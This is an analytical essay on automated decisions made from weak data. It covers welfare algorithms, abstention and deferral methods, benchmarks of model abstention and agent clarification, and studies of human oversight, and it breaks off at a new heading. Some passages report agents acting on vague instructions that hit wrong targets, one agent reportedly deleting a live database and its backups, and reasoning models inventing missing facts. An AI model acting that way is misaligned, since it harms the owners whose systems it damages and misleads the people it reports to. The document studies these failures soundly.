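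According to the evidence in the South African High Court case *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the bank records showed that money had arrived but not why, and the government databases were out of date. If a cousin sends an unemployed woman 700 rand towards a funeral, she is over the limit for that month. Officials had told university researchers that the employment data were one to two years old. Because South Africans move in and out of work so often, the researchers inferred that the system was rejecting 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The organisations suing the government gave the court this estimate, which was based on the age of the records. Nobody had checked a sample of refusals one by one.

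An applicant could appeal online, but the regulations barred her from submitting evidence that was not in her original application. If a database wrongly listed her as employed, she could not send proof that she had lost the job. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

The National Treasury defended the checks, arguing that no other method could prove income as reliably on such a scale. It also argued that leaving gifts and loans out of the definition of income could add up to 60 billion rand a year to the cost of the grant. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but the 2024–25 budget covered only about 8 million, according to the applicants in the court case. Wrongful refusals helped keep the grant within its budget, so the state had little reason to look for them.

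Judge Twala accepted that a grant needs safeguards, but in January 2025 he ruled against the bank and database checks. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, he found them unlawful and "designed to exclude eligible people" (*SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, 2026). He also ruled that gifts and one-off payments must not count towards the limit (allAfrica, *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*). The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026).

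If the finding of deliberate exclusion stands, poor data explain only part of this case. The objective in the regulations was to pay people without means, but the officials who designed the checks were also trying to limit how many people were paid. They would then have put up some resistance to better databases.

### Australia's aged care tool

In the newest of these schemes, trained assessors collect the data. Since November 2025, they have interviewed older Australians who want subsidised help at home and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then sorts people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, insists the system contains no artificial intelligence. The government wanted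 consistent decisions for thousands of people. Assessors cannot change a result they disagree with, although earlier departmental guidance had promised them an override.

The eight levels of support are worth from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year, so an error of one level can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* explains why such errors are hard to measure. Ideally, developers would assess many people, record the services they received, and determine which services led to good results. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts read assessments and estimated how much support each person would need, though experts can disagree about the same person. Their opinion became a proxy for need, much as cost did in the American hospital program.

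Nobody has published an error rate for the tool. HelloCare (2026) reported that it had attracted 989 requests for review by mid-June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous arrangements. That is about nine times as many a month. In a set of outcomes listed by Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those they decided. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

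These figures are good evidence that the tool makes serious mistakes, but they can't reliably show how often it does so among everyone it has assessed. People with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review, and anyone who received too much support has no reason to. Publicity may also explain part of the rise in requests.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, announced an inquiry in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had cited trials and consultations on previous versions of the tool as if they concerned the current one, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm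 unfair*. The department had also failed to carry out the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on openness about automated decisions.

The Ombudsman wants the law to let assessors correct the tool's result. A bill to allow this, from the opposition, the Greens and an independent senator, had passed the Senate by early July 2026. It would have let a qualified assessor overrule the tool if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The House of Representatives later rejected the bill. Since then, a Senate committee has also called for a legal right to override the tool, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

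The government has promised a weaker measure that would let assessors refer a decision to the department in exceptional circumstances. It expects this to begin in January 2027, but the Ombudsman doubts that it will be enough. An independent review of the assessments should follow in the first half of 2027. The bill was limited too, because it would have let assessors correct only results that were too low. Results that were too high would have stood, and the programme would have cost more.

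### How far the cases generalise

These five schemes became well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automation on poor records fails. The published figures also measure different things, and each leaves some people out.

| Scheme | Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | \$1.73 billion | Debts raised unlawfully | Whether each person had in fact been overpaid |
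| MiDAS | 93% and 47.5% | Fraud findings that two reviews rejected | Fraud that the system missed |
| Child benefit | 59% | Suspended claimants later confirmed as eligible | Emigrants whom the travel data missed |
| Distress grant | 35% (estimate) | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
| Aged care tool | 59% | Decisions changed, among those that reviewers decided | Everyone who did not ask for a review |

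The same scheme can look dreadful or nearly harmless, depending on which group its errors are measured against. HMRC predicted before the rollout that its checks would catch fewer than 1 per cent of eligible recipients, and it was right, since 14,000 families are about 0.2 per cent of 6.9 million. But a family whose payment was suspended was more likely than not to be entitled to it. The share of suspended families who were entitled is the figure to use in deciding whether to suspend payments before asking families about their eligibility.

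Machine learning had little to do with most of these failures. Robodebt's central error was dividing annual earnings by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings. A learning system could have learned from other people's records that earnings often stop and start, and it might have reported a low probability that a particular debt was real, but it could not have worked out from an annual total which months a particular person had worked. Some of the legal rules were also at fault. South Africa's High Court also struck down the rule that people could apply only online, and perfectly accurate databases would not have changed that.

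Agencies also made large errors without these systems, often by missing fraud and overpayments rather than by making false accusations. Before MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment office missed both during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that the state's auditor put the cost of the office's mistakes at \$260 million. In 2020, as the pandemic put people out of work, the agency paid claims without verifying eligibility and overpaid an estimated \$3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). These sums can't be compared directly with a rate of false accusations, but they explain why a state would want an automated check. No comparable error rate is available for the caseworkers who did the job before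 Robodebt and the aged care tool, so the claim that they did it better rests mostly on complaints.

The British scheme comes closest to a fair comparison, because HMRC ran it twice with the same objective and the same kind of travel data. The pilot found a higher share of ineligible claims than HMRC's ordinary enquiries did. Of all the matches investigated, including those that the PAYE check removed, 54 per cent were ineligible in the pilot and 38 per cent in the rollout.

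The missing PAYE check cannot explain the difference, because these percentages include the cases it removed in both rounds. HMRC attributes the drop to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone. The longer search period may also have contributed. But the early check did change who lost money in the meantime. In the rollout, PAYE records eventually cleared 22 per cent of the matches, more than 5,000 families, and HMRC could have checked those records before it stopped any payments.

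## How a system can recognise weak data and decline to act

HMRC could have held back the child benefit suspensions that its own wage records contradicted. A system that acts without staff needs a way to measure its own uncertainty and a rule for when that uncertainty should stop it from acting. Researchers use "abstention" for declining to decide a case, and "deferral" for then passing the case to a person or another system.

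### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, the earlier one on character recognition. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and declining costs $d$. If the most likely answer has probability $p_{\max}$, deciding costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average, so the system should decide only when

$$p_{\max}\geq 1-d$$

With $d=0.2$, a bank's software decides when it is at least 80 per cent sure either that a payment is honest or that it is fraudulent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the software doesn't need exact probabilities far from the cut-off.

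The cut-offs move if some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose refusing an honest payment costs the bank 1 unit, approving a fraudulent one costs 9, and a phone call that settles the matter costs 0.5. The bank should then approve the payment when the chance of fraud is below 5.6 per cent, refuse it when the chance is above 50 per cent, and call the customer in between.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. If software reports a probability of 0.95 for cases where it is right 60 per cent of the time, the average loss per decision is 0.4, twice the loss from declining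 at $d=0.2$.

### Selective classification

An owner may not know what an error costs, but may know what error rate she can accept or how many cases her staff can take. Selective classification starts from either figure. It adds to the classifier $f$ a second function $g$, which equals 1 when the system decides and 0 when it abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures the result by coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases:

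$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. As an example of the trade-off, a bank might rank 1,000 payments by the software's confidence and remove the least confident first.

| Payments the software decides | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
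| The 800 most confident | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| The 500 most confident | 50% | 10 | 2% |

A bank that can accept 5 per cent errors would choose 80 per cent coverage. One with enough staff to examine 500 payments could reduce the error rate to 2 per cent. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes the first problem, maximising coverage at a fixed risk, from the second, minimising risk at a fixed coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method addresses the first. It takes a trained classifier, a labelled sample and a target error rate, and looks for a cut-off that meets the target with a chosen level of confidence.

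This works only if the software's mistakes are concentrated among its less confident answers. If the 100 errors had been spread evenly over the ranking, removing 200 payments would have left the error rate at 10 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, produces a set of possible answers instead of one. A system can act when the set contains a single answer and decline when it contains several. A bank using the method could, for example, aim for sets that contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time.

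1. The bank trains a model, then sets aside 99 other payments whose outcomes it knows.
2. It scores each of the 99 as one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7, as the cut-off.
4. For a new payment, it keeps every answer that would score 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

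If the model rates a payment 95 per cent likely to be honest, the set contains only "honest", and the system approves the payment. If it rates a payment 60 per cent likely to be honest, the set contains both answers, and the system declines to act.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the guarantee for a new case with inputs $X_{n+1}$ and outcome $Y_{n+1}$:

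$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1}\in C_n(X_{n+1})\}\geq 1-\alpha$$

where $C_n$ is the set and $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate, here 10 per cent. The condition is exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains as the data having the same joint probability in whatever order they come. If the new payment is exchangeable with the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument never mentions the quality of the model. A poor model simply produces more sets with two answers.

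The guarantee covers all payments together, including those with two-answer sets, which always contain the right answer. The error rate on the payments the system acts on can therefore be higher than the overall miss rate. If 40 per cent of payments get both answers and the overall miss rate is 10 per cent, all the misses fall among the other 60 per cent, and the system is wrong on about 17 per cent of the payments it acts on.

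Coverage is also an average over different kinds of payment. It could be 95 per cent for supermarkets, which make up nine-tenths of payments, and 45 per cent for a new kind of shop, and still average 90 per cent. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), no method can promise coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, unless it always lists every possible answer. The bank could calibrate separately for the new shops, but with fewer than nine resolved payments from them, the procedure would have to return both answers every time, which is sensible with so little data.

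### Learning to defer

Sending every declined payment to an investigator helps only if she does better than the software on those payments. Learning to defer trains the software to predict when she will. The training data are past cases, her decision on each, and what turned out to be true. From these the software estimates $a(x)$, her chance of being right on a case with features $x$. If consulting her costs $c$ on the scale where an error costs 1, the software should hand over the case when

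$$a(x)-c>p_{\max}(x)$$

Suppose the software's confidence in its decision is 70 per cent, a human reviewer is right on 85 per cent of similar cases, and consulting her carries a penalty of 0.05. The software should hand the case over, because the reviewer scores 0.80 after the penalty and the software scores 0.70. But if the software's confidence is 55 per cent and the reviewer is right only 58 per cent of the time, she scores 0.53, so the software should keep the case despite its low confidence.

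The estimate describes one person under particular conditions. If a long shift lowers her accuracy from 85 to 70 per cent, the software should stop sending her the first kind of case, but it will keep doing so until somebody updates the estimate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies methods that adapt as experts' accuracy and availability change. In its hardest test, an expert's accuracy can drift between perfect and no better than random guessing. These methods can adjust only as fast as the true outcomes arrive.

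Workload is another problem, because the software may select more cases for deferral than staff can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum for each person in each batch of cases, such as a day's work, because a manageable monthly total can still overload staff if most of it arrives on one morning. If the software selects 300 payments for deferral and staff can take 100, it should defer those where human review helps most, and it still needs a rule for the other 200. HMRC's rollout had both problems, with many more cases than the pilot and less experienced staff.

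### Paying for more evidence

The system may also be able to get more data before it decides. Suppose an action has a 0.60 chance of being right, with a gain of 1 if it is right and a loss of 9 if it is wrong.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 9 | −3.0 |
| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Check first, then act only if right | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 | 0.6 minus the cost of the check |

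A check that reveals the truth is therefore worth running if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 0.6. A check that is correct 90 per cent of the time is worth only 0.18, because acting on a favourable result yields $0.54\times1-0.04\times9=0.18$. A check that is correct only 80 per cent of the time is worth nothing. Even after a favourable result, the action has only an 86 per cent chance of being right, below the 90 per cent that these payoffs require, so the system would do nothing whatever the result.

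A system that put the chance at 0.95 would act immediately rather than give up 0.5 for a perfect check, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game.

### Confident, well calibrated and wrong

All these methods estimate uncertainty from the available data, so they can miss errors that don't show up in those data. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 8 per cent, about 8 per cent turn out to be positive. At the bank whose customers report only seven frauds in ten, a model that predicts 8 per cent fraud for a group of payments will match the bank's other records. But the true rate is 11.4 per cent, above the bank's threshold for refusing a payment. The software approves the whole group, and no confidence score flags the error.

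Conformal prediction doesn't help here, because the bank calibrates it on the same files. Its guarantee therefore applies to what the files will record, so when the bank misses a fraud, a prediction of honesty counts as correct.

Selective labels do similar damage by leaving cases out. Suppose loan officers rejected some applicants after interviews that nobody recorded. Among applicants with a certain income, 5 per cent of those approved defaulted, while 20 per cent of those rejected would have. A model trained on the approved loans will predict a 5 per cent default rate for everyone with that income, and it will look accurate on a test set drawn from the same loans. The lender cannot tell from its repayment records that rejected and approved applicants are not exchangeable. It could find out by granting a few loans at random and accepting the losses.

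Calibration also becomes outdated. The Facebook vaccination survey's error grew so quickly in early 2021 that an error margin fitted to the official count in January would have been far too narrow by May.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) identifies a related gap in the usual method for language models, which scores how uncertain a model is about each answer and rejects answers that are too uncertain. On a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, the signal that separated right answers from wrong ones did not show which questions had answers. A model can give a low uncertainty score to its answer even when the question rests on a false premise.

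### Do language models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, but it omits the dog's weight, on which the dose depends. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting the facts before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgements matched human labels on 88 per cent of a sample.

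Bigger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by an average of 24 per cent in two models compared with their originals. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that were more accurate in general tended to abstain less. An instruction describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless refusals.

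Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later work finds a similar pattern. Gu, Li and colleagues measured separately how often a model noticed missing information and how often it then declined to answer (*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, 2026). They trained two fairly small open models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not.

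| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, before | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, after | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Before training, the models acted on fewer than half of the gaps they detected, and afterwards on nearly all of them. Training also lowered accuracy on complete questions by four or five percentage points. Simply instructing the models to check for missing information raised abstention to 52.7 and 65.8 per cent, so much of the gain needed no training. Even the trained Qwen model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once.

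*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies Chow's trade-off by stating in the prompt a reward of between 0.2 and 0.8 for replying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated reward. An owner could then adjust the model's caution to suit the stakes by changing that reward, without retraining the model.

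### Do agents ask before they act?

An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, can do more damage than a model that only answers questions, but it can also ask for missing information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied a fact only if asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

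| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent fails a task in this test if it misses even one fact. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61 per cent of the missing facts on the database tasks but still failed most of those tasks. Many gaps became apparent only after work had begun. With the task description but no access to the database, the model found just 11 per cent of the gaps, so asking questions only at the start would not have been enough.

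*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version had complete instructions, and in the other six the goal, the context or the rules were either vague or absent. Across 20,160 runs, success fell from 76.5 per cent with complete instructions to between 0 and 33.7 per cent with the other versions.

The zero needs careful interpretation because it comes from the version with no rules stated, where agents completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks but the researchers marked them against restrictions the agents had never been told about. The agents' questions also went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the success rate if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. It would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the rules were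 missing, because agents rarely asked about rules. A missing prohibition is harder to notice than a missing goal because the instruction can still look complete.

How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs under one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent under the other three.

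Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, looked at the harm from acting on a vague instruction. They wrote 2,208 prompts for routine operations, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly each prompt identified the action, its target and its possible consequences. The agents ran without anyone confirming their actions. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than the task required. (The paper's abstract gives that range for all runs, which would be worse.)

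A system should require stronger evidence before acting when a mistake would cause a larger loss. Yet the agents were barely less likely to act when there were cues that a mistake would spread or be irreversible. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working in a test environment deleted the live database and its backups.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. Researchers deliberately created the gaps in all these tests, so the results are better evidence of whether agents react to missing information than of how often real instructions lack it.

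### When doing nothing also causes harm

The examples so far valued doing nothing at zero. A ship's crew can't assume that if the object on the radar may be an incoming missile. If doing nothing costs $D$, the system should act when

$$p>\frac{L-D}{L+B}$$

With a gain $B$ of 1 and a loss $L$ of 9, the threshold for acting is 90 per cent when waiting causes no loss and 50 per cent when waiting causes a loss of 4. Designers therefore have to value the default as carefully as the action, and its value may change with the situation. For example, stopping when in doubt is fairly safe for a driverless car in a quiet street but very dangerous on a railway crossing.

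On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it began to move again, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

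According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was programmed to choose between pulling over and staying put by the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this one as a side impact, so it pulled over to get out of traffic. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the least possible risk.

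The car's sensors had picked up evidence against moving. Carrier Management (2024) reported that most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidar, the car's laser sensor, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and had lost her seconds before the impact. The car stopped only after a spinning wheel, which her body was obstructing, triggered a fault response. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

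Staying put could also do harm. Stalled Cruise taxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. But moving could do far more harm. If the harm of blocking a lane for half a minute is 1 and the harm of moving with a person under the car is 1,000, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below one in a thousand. A car that has just hit an unidentified object and lost track of a pedestrian cannot establish that the chance is that low.

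Remote staff could also have checked the car's decision. They had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its units and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. A system that learned when to wait from its own driving record would therefore have had almost no examples to learn from. It could instead follow a fixed rule, which requires no examples, to stay still after hitting anything unidentified until a person has checked.

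## How this differs from human-machine teaming

Goldfarb and Lindsay use "human-machine teaming" to describe work where data are plentiful but nobody can decide in advance what each outcome is worth. For example, a doctor who chooses a treatment after an accurate scan has to weigh the possible outcomes for that particular patient. Cruise's remote staff could have helped in a different way, because they might have noticed something that the car's software had missed.

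| | Human-machine teaming | Fixed objective with poor data |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Settled values | Evidence about the case |
| What a person can supply | The worth of each outcome, case by case | Facts that the system lacks |
| Who has authority to act | The person | The system, unless its owners add a reviewer |
| How it usually fails | The person misjudges the values, or gives the prediction too much or too little weight | The system acts on a wrong prediction |

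The two arrangements can look identical from outside, since in both a person may sit at a screen and press a button to approve.

### What a reviewer can add

Suppose a share $q$ of a system's proposed actions are wrong. A reviewer stops a share $c$ of the wrong ones and a share $w$ of the right ones. As before, a right action gains $B$, a wrong one loses $L$, and doing nothing is worth zero. Her review then changes the average result by

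$$q\,c\,L-(1-q)\,w\,B$$

If she has only the system's information and can't tell right proposals from wrong ones, she stops the same share of both, so $w=c$ and the expression becomes $c\,[qL-(1-q)B]$. Her best policy is then to refuse either nothing or everything, and the bank could program that without employing her. With the bank's payoffs of $B=1$ and $L=9$, the bracket is −0.5 if 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, so each refusal makes things worse on average. If 40 per cent are wrong, the bracket is +3.0 and she should refuse everything.

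If she can phone the customer, she might catch 80 per cent of the wrong proposals and stop only 5 per cent of the right ones. With $q$ at 5 per cent, her review would then add $0.36-0.05$, or about 0.31 per payment, before the cost of her time. The gain comes from the phone call, unless she reads the original evidence better than the software does.

She also needs time to decide and the power to hold the payment. Few of the welfare reviewers had all three. Australia's aged care assessors could not change a result, and HMRC's temporary staff did not have the wage records.

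### How well people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

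People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.23 gap means that a randomly chosen result from the combination beats one from the better performer about 44 per cent of the time.

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% interval |
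|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person alone better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Two of the tasks in the pool show how this happens. The same researchers ran both, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the AI scored 69, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

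The averages are a weak guide to any particular system, because the results varied widely and about 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments. The researchers also warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble how organisations use AI.

The experiments are an imperfect example of human-machine teaming because the experimenters had already decided what counted as a good answer. A person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95 per cent of the systems, but in the decision tasks participants could not improve their scores by applying their own values. Their position was much like that of someone reviewing a system with a fixed objective.

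The results are less informative about reviewing a system that has poor data. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether ten factors affected performance, including the type of task, the AI's explanations and the participants' background. They did not test the effect of the person knowing something the AI did not. An experimenter also knows the right answers, so she can tell whether the person or the AI is more accurate. A bank that learns about only seven frauds in ten can't find this out from its own files, so it doesn't know whether its case is like the hotel reviews or the birds.

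Newer experiments, all with generative AI, had similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that find new experiments, read them and add their results to the pool. By late October 2026 the pool held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone.

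The update differs from the 2024 study on two points. Explanations from the AI, which had made no measurable difference before, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the work was associated with better results against both standards. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division beforehand, too few to tell whether it helped. These are associations across studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test them. They checked the AI agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, and the pool excludes research that has not yet passed peer review.

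Dividing the work between a person and the system suits cases where the data is poor. An agency could ask the person to find the one fact the system lacks, such as whether a family has come home by ferry, instead of asking her to repeat the whole decision from the same data.

### Automation bias and Green's critique

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the two errors it produces. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow its advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Both experts and novices make these errors.

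The participants who judged hotel reviews would have scored higher if they had followed their machine every time. Following a machine is a bias only when a person stops looking for contrary evidence, or has some and disregards it. Poor data make the omission error especially likely, because a system that can't detect that a record is out of date won't raise an alert about it.

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Officials with discretion often misjudge when the algorithm is wrong. None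 of the seven documents that require meaningful involvement defines it precisely enough for anyone to check.

One of his examples is live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, officers arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

Green also objects that a rule requiring a person to catch mistakes lets an agency adopt a system too poor to use on its own. When the system fails, the blame falls on a junior employee who had little chance of stopping it. Green would instead require the agency to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for important decisions, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

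Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so human oversight does not always fail. In the pooled experiments, people with AI also generally outperformed people alone, which counts against going back to unaided officials. This only partly answers Green, because people can improve by adopting the AI's good answers while still missing the bad ones, which are his concern.

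HMRC's pilot is a better counterexample. Its experienced staff, who had wage records and permission to close a case, caught wrong matches before any payment stopped. This suggests that Green's conclusion applies most strongly to reviewers who have nothing to check the machine against, and it supports his demand for evidence about each arrangement. An agency could gather some of this evidence by slipping cases with known errors into its reviewers' queue. If they catch 30 of 100, review misses about 70 per cent of such errors, though the test wouldn't cover kinds of error the agency had not thought to include.

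### The Patriot shootdowns

Reviewers with full authority can still lack the time to use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado as it returned to base, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the plane was shot down, killing the pilot.

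A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. The crew followed the rules of engagement, and they had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

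In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board pointed out that real threats were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who had seen the system work well in training would not expect so many false alarms.

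Waiting was dangerous too, since a real missile could have killed the crew. A second operator at the same console would have had the same minute to decide and the same incomplete information. A working data link to other units would have given the crew evidence that did not depend on their own radar's classification.

### The strike on the school in Minab

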